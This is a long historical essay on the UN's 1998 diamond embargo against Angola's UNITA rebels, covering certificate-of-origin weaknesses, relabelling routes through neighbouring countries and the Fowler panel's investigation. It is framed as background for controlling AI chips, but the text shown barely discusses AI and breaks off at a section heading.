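# From UN Sanctions on UNITA to the Kimberley Process, and What the Path Suggests for AI Chips

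## Angola's war, UNITA and the trade in rough diamonds before 1998

In June 1998 the United Nations Security Council banned trade in the diamonds that UNITA, the rebel side in Angola's civil war, sold to pay for its army. UNITA still managed to sell diamonds, and a UN panel published the names of those who had broken the ban. In January 2003, after long talks with diamond companies and campaign groups, governments introduced the Kimberley scheme, a worldwide certificate system whose members may not trade rough (uncut) diamonds with non-members. This history matters to anyone designing trade controls, including controls on the chips that train and run advanced AI, because an embargo that hardly worked against one rebel movement grew in under five years into a rule for nearly the whole rough diamond trade.

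### Two peace accords and a third war

After Angola became independent from Portugal in 1975, the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA) fought the MPLA government in Luanda. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the government, while South Africa and the United States backed UNITA and its leader, Jonas Savimbi. These foreign backers lost interest as the Cold War ended, and in May 1991 Savimbi and President José Eduardo dos Santos signed the Portuguese-mediated Bicesse accord. It provided for a ceasefire, the merger of the two armies, and elections under international observation.

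The single army was not ready in time for the elections. According to *UNAVEM's Mandate Adjusted*, a United Nations history of the mission that observed the accord, the government had demobilised about 80 percent of the planned number of troops by early October 1992 and UNITA a much smaller proportion. The new army was formally created two days before the vote of 29 and 30 September. Dos Santos won 49.6 percent of the presidential vote and Savimbi 40.07 (sometimes printed as 40.7), so the law required a second round, which never took place. UNITA, which had also lost the parliamentary vote by 54 percent to 34, alleged massive fraud. Investigators went to all 18 provinces and found no conclusive evidence of it, and the UN's representative called the elections "generally free and fair". UNITA then began seizing towns, and by the end of October there was heavy fighting in the capital.

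About 300,000 people died in the next two years, according to an estimate in *A Rough Trade*, the December 1998 report in which Global Witness, a small British campaign group, drew attention to UNITA's diamonds. The Security Council embargoed arms and fuel for UNITA in September 1993. In November 1994 the two sides signed a second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, which required UNITA to move its troops into camps and disarm them. In return, UNITA would get ministries and provincial governorships, and some of its men would join the national police.

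This happened only in part. In a UN Security Council (1997) debate that August, Angola's speaker complained that the country still had two armies. The parties set a new deadline of 1 April 1998 and missed it, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame. In the middle of that year, UNITA still held its two headquarters towns, Andulo and Bailundo, according to a United Nations (1998) report. The government broke the ceasefire as well, and by late 1998 Angola again faced full-scale civil war, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

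Diamonds were one reason neither side would end the war. Savimbi told the newspaper Le Figaro in May 1996 that UNITA kept the northeastern diamond areas because it needed them to survive. In June 1997 the government took 10 to 15 percent of these areas by force.

### What diamonds did for UNITA

Grant (2012), in *The Kimberley Process at ten*, puts American aid to UNITA between 1986 and 1991 at 15 to 50 million dollars a year. Smuggled diamonds brought in about 100 million dollars in 1990 and 300 million in 1991, so UNITA was earning more from diamonds than it received from Washington before the aid ended. South Africa's military help is harder to value. Diamond income kept the war going after UNITA's foreign sponsors withdrew. Neither Grant nor Smillie, who had served on a UN panel on Sierra Leone's diamonds before writing *Dirty Diamonds* (2002), holds that diamonds caused the war, which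 was already fifteen years old by 1990.

UNITA could mine diamonds during the war because much of Angola's output came from alluvial deposits, stones that rivers have washed out of volcanic rock and scattered through gravel near the surface. One person with a shovel and a sieve can work these deposits for a few days or a few months, as the fighting allows. In Botswana or Russia, a mine typically follows a kimberlite pipe, a column of volcanic rock that takes heavy capital to dig and that a company can fence. An armed group can mine alluvial stones without engineers or investors as long as it controls the ground, so UNITA's income rose and fell with its hold on the Cuango valley and the two Lunda provinces in the northeast.

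Rough diamonds are also easy to smuggle, because they are small and do not set off metal detectors. De Beers, the dominant diamond company, later assumed an average value of 300 dollars a carat for Angolan rebel stones. A carat is a fifth of a gram, so a kilogram at that price is worth 1.5 million dollars.

The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), better known as the Fowler Report, gives the fullest account of what UNITA did with its diamonds. UNITA worked some mines itself, using its own people or requisitioned labour. It also took a share of what independent diggers found on its territory and let outside buyers operate there for a commission. To pay for weapons, it assembled parcels of diamonds worth 4 to 5 million dollars, about three kilograms at the price above. Its valuers agreed on each parcel's value with valuers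 brought by the arms broker.

UNITA also used diamonds to buy foreign support. Savimbi gave large quantities of diamonds and cash to Mobutu Sese Seko, president of neighbouring Zaire until 1997, who let UNITA bring in and store weapons there. UNITA kept most of its wealth in caches of rough diamonds under Savimbi's personal control and sold them as needed. This wealth could not be seized by freezing bank accounts, and the stockpile meant that losing a diamond field did not immediately cut off UNITA's income.

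Global Witness put UNITA's diamond revenue from 1992 to 1998 at no less than 3.72 billion dollars: 600 million in each of the first three years, 320 million in 1995, 700 million in both 1996 and 1997, and 200 million in 1998. Most of these figures come from country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, and Global Witness calls them approximations. They do not fully agree with one of the Unit's own reports, from late 1996, which put UNITA's takings for much of the war since 1992 at about 1.5 billion dollars, while the yearly figures add up to 2.1 billion by the end of 1995. The order of magnitude is still hard to doubt, because Angola's diamonds raised about 700 million dollars in 1995 and legal sales accounted for only 147 million of that.

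### From the river to Antwerp

The supply chain began with the garimpeiros, unlicensed diggers who were often in constant debt to the buyers and to whoever had lent them equipment. They often split their finds evenly with UNITA or whoever else controlled the land. Small dealers bought the stones on the spot or across the border in Zaire. On the government's side, the state diamond company, Endiama, licensed a few firms to buy the diggers' stones. These firms used subcontractors who earned a commission on what they brought in. The UN Security Council's panel observed that this gave the subcontractors a financial incentive not to worry about where the stones came from.

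De Beers, a South African company, dominated the trade. Its mines and partnerships produced about half of the world's gem diamonds by value, and its London arm, the Central Selling Organisation, sorted, valued and sold around 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds. About ten times a year it held a sale, called a sight, where it offered fewer than 200 chosen customers a box of stones each, at a price De Beers had set. Customers could refuse the box but rarely did.

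This arrangement held prices steady only as long as nobody else sold large quantities cheaply. De Beers therefore used offices in Antwerp and Africa to buy stones sold on the open market outside its contracts. When Angolan diggers flooded that market in 1992, De Beers bought about two thirds of the extra supply, and its chairman told shareholders that this showed the company's financial strength. Most of those stones came from areas that UNITA controlled. Global Witness acknowledged that no international embargo prohibited such purchases before 1998, though Human Rights Watch had argued in 1994 that they broke Angolan law. De Beers kept buying Angolan stones until 1999, when it stopped all purchases except the output of one mine.

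The UN panel put Antwerp's share of the world's rough diamond trade at nearly 80 percent, or about 5 billion dollars a year. The city's import check was thorough by the standards of the business, since an expert examined every declared parcel. But in 1995 about ten experts shared some 312 parcels a day, and they checked only weight and value. Besides roughly 3,500 registered traders, the city had a "grey" market that the panel estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 dealers, jewellers, manufacturers and brokers.

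### Origin, provenance and the mixed parcel

A diamond's origin is the country where it was mined, and its provenance is the country from which it was last shipped. Customs offices mostly cared about provenance, which is what national trade statistics need, and they often recorded it as origin. In 1999, according to Smillie, Britain recorded 41 percent of its imports of unsorted rough diamonds as Swiss, although Switzerland has no diamond mines. Dealers had re-invoiced the stones in the free trade zones at Zurich and Geneva airports, and the Swiss authorities kept no statistics on what passed through. Many of the same stones then counted as British when they were shipped back to Switzerland.

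Some declarations of origin were false. Between 1994 and 1999 Belgium recorded $2.2 billion worth of rough diamonds as Liberian, although Liberia had never produced more than $10 or $15 million worth in a year. Smillie doubts that most of them were ever in Liberia.

People in the diamond trade disagreed about whether an expert could tell where stones came from by looking at them. Diamonds from one mine tend to share a range of shapes, colours and flaws, and traders told Global Witness that they could name the mine from an unmixed parcel. But stones from different countries can look very alike. Once a dealer mixes stones from several rivers, the parcel loses the overall pattern that an expert relies on, and polishing removes any clues left in the individual stones. De Beers said that a buyer in Tel Aviv or New York had no idea where a stone came from and took the seller's word for it.

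Global Witness thought this far too convenient. Angolan stones were unusually good, while most of Zaire's were flattish and greenish, so anyone wanting to hide Angolan stones would need a great many similar ones from somewhere else. It estimated that Angola supplied about a fifth of De Beers's sales in 1996 and 1997, and asked what so large a quantity could have been mixed with. The argument is a good one against a company that saw thousands of carats a week, but much weaker when a customs officer has only one small parcel to judge.

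Even if an expert could always tell that a diamond was Angolan, that would not have shown which side of the war it came from. Diggers worked on both sides of the front line, and buyers pooled what they collected. The UN panel found that by the time the stones reached Luanda, nobody could tell which came from UNITA's territory and which from the government's.

### How much of the trade paid for wars

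In March 2000 Andrew Coxon, De Beers's director of diamond buying, estimated that conflict diamonds, meaning rough stones that rebel movements sell to finance a war, had made up 3.7 percent of the 6.8 billion dollars' worth of rough diamonds mined in 1999. This became the industry's "4 percent". Smillie reprints the calculation:

| Country | Carats | Price per carat | Coxon's total |
|---|---|---|---|
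| Angola | 433,000 | $300 | $150 million |
| Sierra Leone | 350,000 | $200 | $70 million |
| Democratic Republic of Congo (formerly Zaire) | 194,000 | $180 | $35 million |

He also caught a multiplication error in it. The Angolan stones come to 130 million dollars, not 150 million, which lowers the share to about 3.5 percent. The inputs are a bigger concern than this error. A UN report of April 2001 put UNITA's smuggling in 1999 at 300 million dollars or more, and using that figure in the first row raises the share to about 6 percent.

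Campaigners gave far higher figures. Espelund (2002), in *Blood Out of a Stone*, reports that Global Witness at one point in the late 1990s put conflict diamonds at almost 20 percent of world trade by value, but gives no breakdown. Smillie also arrived at 20 percent, but for all illicit diamonds, including those stolen from mines or smuggled to avoid tax or launder money. He compared five West African countries' official exports with Belgium's recorded imports from them. The gap averaged 663 million dollars a year between 1994 and 1999, about a tenth of world production. To this he added about 5 percent for smuggling out of Angola, another 5 percent for Belgian imports from Congo-Brazzaville, which mines few diamonds, and a further amount for theft from mines elsewhere. He acknowledges that the total counts some stones twice.

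So the two sides were partly counting different things, and the choice of year mattered too. Coxon's figure is for 1999, when UNITA had already lost much of its diamond-producing territory. Global Witness's revenue figures imply that in 1996 or 1997 UNITA alone would have supplied about a tenth of a market of the size Coxon used, well above 4 percent but well below 20. Smillie's estimate is probably more useful for policing the trade, because it measures the flow of undocumented stones, among which rebel diamonds could be hidden.

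### What a Security Council embargo requires of states

The Security Council has no customs officers of its own, so it relies on member states to enforce its trade bans. Its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, bind every member state. Each state must use its own laws and police to stop its nationals, and ships and aircraft under its flag, from doing what the resolution forbids. The arms and fuel embargo of 1993 worked this way, as did the 1997 measures against foreign travel by UNITA officials and against UNITA's offices abroad. The Council sets up a sanctions committee, on which all its members sit, to oversee such measures. The committee for Angola, which dated from the 1993 resolution, received states' reports on what they had done, approved guidelines and designated the UNITA officials whom the measures covered. It could not fine traders or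 punish governments that never reported. States outside the UN had no obligation to comply, and these included Switzerland, which did not join until 2002. Many diamonds passed through Swiss airports, and De Beers had registered the company that controlled its sales in Switzerland.

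## The 1998 ban on UNITA's diamonds and the Angolan certificate of origin

The UN Security Council used its Chapter VII powers against UNITA in three rounds over five years, and targeted diamonds only in the last. The first round came with *Resolution 864* (1993), adopted on 15 September of that year and in force ten days later. States had to stop arms, military equipment and fuel from entering Angola "other than through named points of entry", which the Angolan government would list. The Council also threatened "trade measures against UNITA" if there was no ceasefire by 1 November, but it took nearly five years to carry out that threat.

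The second round of sanctions came after UNITA had failed to disarm under the Lusaka Protocol. *Security Council resolution 1127 (1997) on the situation in Angola*, of 28 August, required states to bar senior UNITA officials and their adult family members from entering, to close UNITA's offices, and to turn away aircraft flying to or from any Angolan airfield that the government had not listed. These measures took effect on 30 October, according to the United Nations (1997). A freeze on UNITA's bank accounts followed in 1998, together with the diamond ban. The Fowler Report dates the freeze to 1997, but resolution 1127 does not contain one.

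On 12 June 1998 the Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1173 (1998) on the situation in Angola*. UNITA had until 23 June to let the state administration into the areas it still held, including Andulo and Bailundo. If it refused, states would have to freeze the funds of UNITA and its leaders and end official contacts with the leadership in those areas. They would also have to stop sales of mining equipment, vehicles and boats to anyone there, once the Sanctions Committee had sent out guidelines. The diamond ban, which did not depend on guidelines, required states to prohibit the "direct or indirect import" from Angola of any diamonds "not controlled through the Certificate of Origin regime" that the Angolan government ran.

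The measures were due to start on 25 June. The evening before, the Council moved the date to 1 July in *Security Council resolution 1176 (1998) on the situation in Angola*.

### The cost of the warning

The delays were deliberate. According to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *Council to Impose Measures Against UNITA, Effective 25 June, Unless It Cooperates* (1998), the American delegate called the resolution "one last chance" for UNITA, and the Swedish delegate thought a delayed start would give UNITA a useful push to comply. Portugal's delegate pointed out that UNITA had already missed five deadlines that year, including some it had proposed itself.

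UNITA used the time to protect its money. Former members told the UN panel that Savimbi had ordered funds out of the banks before the freeze, and that UNITA then relied more on packets of rough diamonds as currency. The UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000), by a second group of UN investigators, criticized the whole five years. It argued that an earlier diamond ban would have helped to prevent or shorten the war that resumed in 1998, and that the long warning let UNITA hide its diamond business and rearm. The dates support this argument, since UNITA's mines had their best year in 1996 and its foreign partners left the main site in the Cuango valley in October 1997. UNITA took away a stockpile thought to be worth 250 million dollars. When the ban began, Savimbi already had much of the income it was meant to stop.

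Governments were also slow to turn the ban into national law. The European Union adopted its regulations on 28 July 1998, and Switzerland, which had no duty to comply, followed on 25 November. States had until 22 July to tell the Sanctions Committee what they had done, but Global Witness found that Belgium and Israel, two of the main diamond centres, had not reported by 4 December. In May 1999 several countries near Angola still had not made breaking the sanctions an offence.

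### Why the Council banned stones without papers

The paragraph on diamonds does not mention UNITA. The Council prohibited the import of Angolan diamonds without a government certificate. The ban therefore covered uncertified stones from government-held rivers, and it allowed stones from UNITA mines if somebody had obtained certificates for them. Later summaries, including the Fowler Report's own introduction, inaccurately describe a ban on diamonds from areas that UNITA controlled.

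No speaker discusses this choice in the UN's summary of the debate, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. A ban on all Angolan diamonds would have been simpler to enforce, but it would also have cut the income of the government that the Council was trying to support. According to the UN Security Council's monitors, UNITA mined about 600 million dollars' worth of diamonds in 1997, out of a known Angolan total of 960 million. Other producers, licensed and unlicensed, mined the remaining 360 million or so. Several delegates stressed that the sanctions were targeted, and Angola's vice-minister told the Council that his government fully supported the text. Winning that support for an embargo on Angola's own exports would have been much harder.

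The wording also dealt with a problem of proof. If the Council had banned "UNITA diamonds", a customs officer in Antwerp or Tel Aviv would have had to show that a particular stone came from UNITA's side of a moving front line, which nobody could tell by looking at it. Resolution 1173 instead required the importer to produce a certificate of origin, and an Angolan parcel without one was illegal. The Council had taken the same approach twice before, when it let the government name the entry points for arms and fuel and then the permitted airfields. In all three cases, foreign officials only had to check against a list or document issued by the government.

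This gave a great deal of power to one party in a civil war. The Council set no standard for the certificate, did not ask its committee to approve it, and did not require anyone to verify how Angolan officials decided which parcels deserved one. It also asked the government to designate the areas outside state administration, where the bans on mining equipment and vehicles would apply. The Council was more careful with Sierra Leone. In July 2000 it banned that country's rough diamonds and made certified stones exempt only after the responsible committee had reported, with expert advice, on the certificate system.

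Angolan officials had their own reasons not to check closely where diamonds came from. Generals in the government's army were involved in mining, and Global Witness was told that much of the unofficial production outside UNITA's territory was linked to them. Those diamonds needed certificates too, and a strict certificate would have kept out the generals' undocumented diamonds along with UNITA's. Global Witness suggested that this might explain why the government had not tightened its system, but offered no direct evidence of such a decision.

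The certificate was poor, and a Belgian official who suspected a forgery had nothing reliable to compare it with. It had no printed name or title under the signature, and several of the signatories were hard to identify. Belgium asked for a list of authorised signatories and got no answer. The Angolan government had never defined an official stamp, so the stamps varied. The exporter's name appeared on the certificate but not on the import licence, which made it hard to tell who was receiving the goods.

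### A parcel from Andulo to Antwerp

Suppose that in early 1999 UNITA assembles at Andulo a parcel of rough diamonds worth 4.5 million dollars. The parcel is imaginary, but its journey follows practices that the UN Security Council's panel documented.

A UNITA courier takes the diamonds by plane to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. No Angolan official has seen them, so they have no certificate. Under resolution 1127, Burkina Faso should refuse to let a plane from Andulo land, and under resolution 1173 it should refuse the diamonds. Instead, someone from the president's office meets the courier and provides an escort, so customs officers do not interfere. Dealers from Antwerp examine the stones and pay in cash. UNITA is paid before the parcel reaches a country where anyone might ask for a certificate.

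The buyer then has to get the stones into Antwerp. If the buyer declares them as Angolan, the Belgian authorities will ask for the certificate, and its absence should stop the import. If the buyer declares them as Congolese or South African, they need no certificate of origin, because in 1998 stones from countries other than Angola required only a customs declaration and some supporting documents. An expert at the city's Diamond Office weighs and values the parcel, but can catch the lie only by recognising Angolan stones by eye. The buyer can also bring the stones in through another European Union country, in which case Belgium requires a statistical report but no import licence. Or the buyer can carry three kilograms of diamonds past customs without declaring them and sell them to a polisher.

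So Belgium checked for the certificate at only one point, and only if the importer had said the diamonds came from Angola. This would stop an honest trader with missing papers, but a smuggler could avoid the check by not naming Angola as the origin. The words "direct or indirect" meant that the parcel was still illegal after its stop in Burkina Faso, but this was of little practical use when its documents didn't mention Angola.

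### Genuine certificates for diamonds from UNITA's territory

Some diamonds from UNITA's areas took the opposite route, through Luanda, and left with real certificates. Savimbi apparently preferred not to sell on the government's side, so large parcels from Andulo did not usually leave this way. The route suited the diggers, who kept part of what they found after UNITA had taken its share.

The diggers could sell to the subcontractors of the five licensed buying companies. According to the panel, practically anyone in Angola could legally own, buy or sell diamonds at the time. (De Beers had told its shareholders that a law of January 1995 would forbid individuals from holding rough diamonds, so either the law had lapsed or it had little effect.) When a subcontractor had gathered enough stones, the mixed parcel went to Luanda, where officials processed it and issued one certificate for all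 of it. The panel had no doubt that some diamonds from UNITA's areas left the country this way.

UNITA could profit from diamonds with a genuine certificate of origin, because it took its share at the river, before anyone filled in the certificate. The certificate truthfully stated that the diamonds were Angolan and that the government had approved their export, so a more secure document would not have helped. To keep UNITA from profiting, the government would have needed to record who dug each stone and where, among many thousands of unlicensed diggers during a war.

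### New papers from other countries

Dealers who wanted to keep Angola out of the documents could get papers in other countries. Global Witness described how this worked in Zambia, Angola's eastern neighbour, which had almost no diamonds of its own. A buyer first obtained a gemstone trading permit from the Ministry of Mines for about 100 dollars a year. The buyer then bought Angolan stones in a Zambian border town or walked into Angola for them, a trip of up to two weeks. Back in Zambia, the Geological Survey valued the stones, usually at a low figure to reduce the tax, and two officials signed the valuation. Another department authorised the export, customs stamped the form, and the diamonds could leave legally. An official told the investigators, "Basically all diamonds here are Angolan." Export papers sometimes even carried a note that the stones were probably from Angola, but the sale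 still went ahead.

This is the best description of relabelling from the period, but the quantities were small. Zambia's official exports for 1998 were 6,253 carats at a declared average of 77 dollars a carat, about 480,000 dollars in total. Even at 300 dollars a carat, to allow for undervaluation, they would have been worth less than half as much as the parcel from Andulo. The UN panel received many reports of smuggling through Zambia but could not confirm the details. Official papers were easy to obtain in Zambia, but most large parcels must have gone by other routes.

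Smugglers could disguise Angolan diamonds more easily by attributing them to a country that had its own mines. The panel received credible information that a trader in South Africa mixed Angolan diamonds with the output of small licensed mines and exported everything as South African. Some stones were half polished first to resemble local semi-processed goods. The Democratic Republic of Congo produced large quantities of alluvial diamonds, so a false Congolese label was hard to disprove. One Antwerp dealer told a trade newsletter in August 1998 that smugglers declared their stones as Congolese or South African and that customs could not tell the difference.

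Other labels should have attracted attention at once because they named countries with no known diamond deposits. Small quantities of diamonds labelled as Rwandan or Ugandan began to appear in Antwerp in late 1998. Many were worth around 450 dollars a carat, far more than typical Congolese stones. In January 1999 South Africa recorded an import of 588 carats from the "Presidence du Togo". Togo's government replied that someone had abused the name of the presidency. A customs office could have rejected such parcels using only a list of the countries that mine diamonds, but most offices recorded only provenance.

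Some of these diamonds may not have been UNITA's. The UN Security Council's monitors thought the Rwandan and Ugandan parcels might contain the better stones from Kisangani, a Congolese town where Ugandan troops were guarding diamond dealers. A false origin proved that somebody was hiding something, but they could have been hiding a link to another war or evading tax.

### The search for a physical test

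Robert Fowler, Canada's ambassador to the UN, took over the Sanctions Committee in January 1999 and toured seven African countries in May. *Report on the Chairman's visit to Central and Southern Africa, May 1999* (Fowler, 1999) records that Angolan ministers and the state diamond company promised to redesign the certificate. De Beers offered to help. Fowler then went to Antwerp to ask whether the industry could identify Angolan diamonds scientifically. A reliable test would have made false papers much less useful, because a laboratory could have checked the stone itself.

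The Diamond High Council, which represented Antwerp's diamond trade, gave the task to Mark Van Bockstael, a geologist who ran its institute of gemology. The World Diamond Council, an industry body that he later served, published his account in *The 20-year journey of the architect of the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. Van Bockstael started with technology that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had developed and brought in specialists from the universities of Leuven and Ghent. They found markers for some Angolan diamonds but concluded after about three months that there would be no quick solution.

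Geology made it hard to tell Angolan diamonds from Congolese ones. Rivers that rise in Angola flow north into Congo, and over a very long time they have carried diamonds across what is now the border. A digger on the Congolese side may find stones from the same source rock as those on the Angolan side, and Van Bockstael's team found the two virtually identical. Better equipment might have traced a stone to its source rock, but it could not have shown which side of the border the stone was mined on.

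This account comes from an industry that had an interest in calling origin hard to identify, and Global Witness had disputed the point the previous December. But even if traders could recognise the origin of a large unmixed parcel, enforcing sanctions required evidence that would also hold up for small or mixed parcels, and no such evidence existed for Congolese and Angolan river diamonds. No test was ready for customs officers to use in 1999, though the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed physical identification as a policy option, alongside tagging diamonds and certificate of origin laws.

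### The certificate of December 1999

Van Bockstael therefore turned to paperwork, and by September he was in Luanda as head of the Diamond High Council's task force on Angola, helping officials design a certificate that would be very hard to forge. The government introduced it in December, eighteen months after the UN Security Council had made the old certificate a condition of legal trade.

The more important change was that the importing country now replied. When a parcel with a certificate arrived in Antwerp, Belgian officials sent an import confirmation back to Luanda, where the Angolans could compare it with their export record. If a dealer forged a certificate, Luanda would receive a confirmation for an export it had never approved. If someone added stones to a real parcel on the way, the weight or value at the two ends would differ, and if a parcel went somewhere else, no confirmation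 would come back. The old certificate had depended on a Belgian official's ability to judge an unfamiliar signature, but now each government had its own record of the shipment and could check the other's.

It could not detect stones that subcontractors had mixed in before the parcel reached Luanda, because those were already in the Angolan record. It also did not cover diamonds that never passed through Luanda. Only Belgium sent confirmations, and a dealer could sell in cities outside Belgium.

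It is impossible to say how much the new system hurt UNITA, because the group lost territory and mines at almost the same time. Government troops had captured Andulo in October 1999, two months before the certificate appeared. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that De Beers had followed the earlier certificate scheme but stopped buying Angolan diamonds that same month. The company was worried about its reputation and evidently did not consider a certificate from Luanda enough to protect it.

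### Why the neighbours needed certificates too

By December 1998, Global Witness had identified the ban's central weakness, which was that only Angolan diamonds needed a certificate of origin. Stricter Belgian checks on Angolan papers gave dealers more reason to declare the same stones as coming from another country, and traders told the group that this was happening. The ban had changed their routes and paperwork much more than the volume of diamonds.

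Trade statistics give weaker support for the claim that the certificate displaced the trade. Zambia's official exports were ten times as high in 1998 as in 1997, as one would expect if dealers were avoiding the Angolan label, but they were still tiny, and Global Witness thought that actual trade through Zambia had fallen that year. The parcels from Rwanda and Uganda appeared after the ban, but also after a new war had begun in Congo. The case therefore depends mainly on what dealers said and on the obvious incentive. It is still strong, because relabelling was cheap and hardly anyone was punished for it.

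Global Witness wanted the Security Council to amend resolution 1173 immediately to require a certificate for every diamond in trade and inspection by independent experts. In June 1999, Fowler suggested a version of this in which all diamond-producing countries might introduce standard, credible certificates, and countries with major diamond exchanges might confiscate any parcel that arrived without one. This would have closed the Zambian route, since a country with no diamond mines could not have issued a certificate. It would also have placed new duties on countries that had nothing to do with Angola's war. Fowler warned against harming the legitimate trade of Botswana and Namibia. At the end of 2000, South Africa had still not adopted a certificate of origin, saying that its existing controls were good enough.

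## How the UN panel investigated the violations and whom the Fowler Report named

In early 1999 the United Nations knew that UNITA was still selling diamonds and buying weapons but had little idea how. The Sanctions Committee relied on what governments told it, and a government that was helping UNITA was unlikely to report itself. After his tours of Africa and Europe, Fowler gave the Security Council 19 recommendations in two reports, in June and July. He recommended, for example, that NATO and the European Union consider a country's compliance with UN sanctions before admitting it. This would have put pressure on Eastern European arms exporters, some of which hoped to join. By then the Council had also agreed to employ its own investigators.

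### Resolution 1237 and the ten investigators

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1237 (1999)*, which passed unanimously on 7 May, provided for expert panels that would work for six months. According to Global Policy Forum's *UN Panel of Experts on Angola Sanctions*, the panels had to investigate reported violations, identify the parties "aiding and abetting" them, and recommend ways to stop them. One panel was to study UNITA's military suppliers and another its money, but the members merged the two at their first meeting, in New York on 26 and 27 August, because the subjects overlapped so much.

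Anders Möllander, Sweden's ambassador in Luanda from 1992 to 1995, chaired the Panel. The vice-chairman was Colonel Otisitswe Tiroyamodimo of Botswana, and the rapporteur was Stanlake Samkange of Zimbabwe, a lawyer who had worked for a former UN Secretary-General. Gilbert Barthe of Switzerland and Melvin Holt of the United States were customs specialists. Bennie Lombard of South Africa covered small arms, Hannes McKay of Namibia diamonds, Olivier Vallée of France finance, and Oleg Ivanov of Russia travel and UNITA's offices abroad. Jinping Cheng of China joined later, presumably to cover petroleum, the one post still open on Global Policy Forum's list. Four of the Council's five permanent members therefore had a national on the Panel, which made its unanimous report harder for them to dismiss. South Africa and Namibia, whose territory UNITA was using, also had nationals on the Panel.

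Fowler did not write the Fowler Report, although people often think he did. He told journalists on 15 March 2000 that he had played no part in writing it, according to a United Nations (2000) summary of the briefing. Another United Nations (2000) press release from the same day wrongly calls him the Panel's chairman. The confusion about his role may have begun with the letter of 10 March that sent the report to the Council, which bears his name. He did recruit Möllander, supervise the Panel overall and take part in its most important interviews.

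### Publicity in place of legal powers

Members of the Panel visited nearly 30 countries and met officials, police, diplomats, companies, campaigners and journalists. They could not compel anyone to talk or give them access. Möllander (2009), in *UN Angola Sanctions*, recalls that they used publicity instead. One government refused to let him see its diamond bourse, saying its controls were perfect. He replied that he would have to record the refusal in a public report, and the Panel visited the bourse the next day. At Entebbe airport, a journalist wanted to know what the Panel had asked Ugandan officials and how they had answered. Möllander described the questions and told the journalist to ask the government for the answers. The matter later came up in Uganda's parliament.

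Fowler had used the same approach with De Beers, warning the company that he would hold it publicly responsible if the Panel found it trading in conflict diamonds. The Panel could be gentler with smaller players. When Möllander approached an Antwerp dealer whom defectors had identified as a former buyer of UNITA's diamonds, the dealer asked whether to bring a lawyer. Möllander said no, because he wanted to understand the business, not to punish anyone. The dealer then confirmed what an informant had told the Panel, and said he had stopped buying from UNITA when it asked him to team up with its arms suppliers.

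Intelligence services helped much less than Möllander had hoped, even when their governments wanted the Panel to succeed. He learned that asking them what they knew was useless, but a precise question, such as who was flying in and out of a particular airport, might get an answer. Fowler received some intelligence that he could not share in a form that would reveal its source. According to a member of his staff, it still pointed the Panel in certain directions and sometimes corroborated what others had said. Some of the evidence behind the report may therefore come from sources the Panel could not examine.

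### The witnesses from Andulo

The Panel's best witnesses became available by luck. After the fall of Andulo in October 1999, several senior UNITA officers changed sides. In January 2000 Fowler, Tiroyamodimo and Samkange went to Luanda and videotaped about 15 hours of interviews. These were the most important witnesses:

- General Jacinto Bandua, who had been in charge of buying UNITA's arms and fuel from January 1996 to December 1998.
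- Colonel Alcides Lucas Kangunga, known as Kallias, who had represented UNITA in Togo and then in Zaire.
- His brother, Colonel Aristides Kangunga, who had placed Savimbi's satellite telephone calls to foreign leaders.
- Lieutenant Colonel José António Gil, who had run the control tower at Andulo.

The interviews took place at a UN building with no Angolan officials present, and the government received no transcript. Of those interviewed, only Bandua and Savimbi's son Araujo Sakaita had been on a list the Angolans saw in advance. The team asked for the others at very short notice, in several cases because an earlier interviewee had mentioned them. The officers had joined the Angolan army at their old ranks, and all said they were speaking freely.

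By then the Panel had been working for four and a half months. Samkange said the Panel used the defectors to confirm or rule out what it had already heard, and never relied on them alone.

### What the Panel required before naming someone

The UN Security Council's Panel wanted more than one trusted source for any finding. To accuse a political leader, it required direct evidence confirmed by at least two other credible sources. It required a "comparable level of proof" for arms dealers and other outsiders.

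Samkange said this political standard was higher than a legal one, because a court might convict someone of bribery on second-hand evidence. Fowler (2025), in *Angola*, still describes the rules as rigorous. They were strict for a body with six months and no legal powers, but Samkange's comparison with a court is too generous, because in court the accused can question the witnesses. The report often identifies one witness who saw an event but does not say who confirmed it, so readers have to trust that someone did.

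The Panel acknowledged that this standard would let important people go unnamed. It knew of allegations against other political leaders but did not publish them. Fowler refused to tell journalists how many African leaders the Panel had left out. Some information arrived too late to check, including the names of people in Zambia linked to diamond deals in Antwerp. The Panel passed these names to the Sanctions Committee, along with details of bank accounts and credit cards.

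### Arms, fuel and money

UNITA captured many of its weapons from government troops. It bought the rest through private brokers, and the Panel found no sign that it dealt directly with the countries that made the weapons. To buy from a state's stocks or factories, a broker needed an end-user certificate, a document in which a government declares that the arms are for its own forces. Mobutu supplied these certificates until his overthrow in May 1997, after which President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo supplied them. UNITA's agent Marcelo Moises Dachala, known as Karriça, collected the certificates and passed them to a broker, Imad Kabir.

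An end-user certificate, like Angola's certificate of origin, was only as reliable as the government that issued it. In 1995 and 1996 someone offered exporters forged certificates in Zambia's name, but Ukraine stopped one sale and Russia cancelled another. The certificates from Zaire and Togo were genuine, so a check for forgery would not have caught them.

The arms arrived by air, and the Panel named several transport operators. One was Victor Bout, who according to Möllander went on delivering weapons to war zones for another eight years. The Panel considered aircraft a good target for enforcement because governments can track and seize them and flights leave paperwork. Gil said that far fewer planes came to Andulo after government forces seized one in mid-1999.

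Fuel was UNITA's weakest point. According to Bandua, UNITA acquired 2.3 million litres between January 1996 and December 1998, enough to fill about 115 tanker trucks. It had only 500,000 litres left when heavy fighting resumed in December 1998, and less than 100,000 the following month. Savimbi then had to approve every withdrawal himself. Earlier supplies had come from Zaire, Congo-Brazzaville and inside Angola. The Panel blamed poor controls and corruption for the supplies from inside Angola.

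UNITA also charged aircraft landing fees of 2,000 to 5,000 dollars. These fees and other levies on trade may have brought in 5 million dollars a month in 1996 and 1997, roughly a tenth of its income from diamonds. Savimbi left some cash with political friends, including 5 million dollars with Eyadéma. He later accused both Eyadéma and President Henri Konan Bédié of Côte d'Ivoire of stealing from him, which helps explain why he preferred to keep his wealth in diamonds.

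### Safe places to sell diamonds

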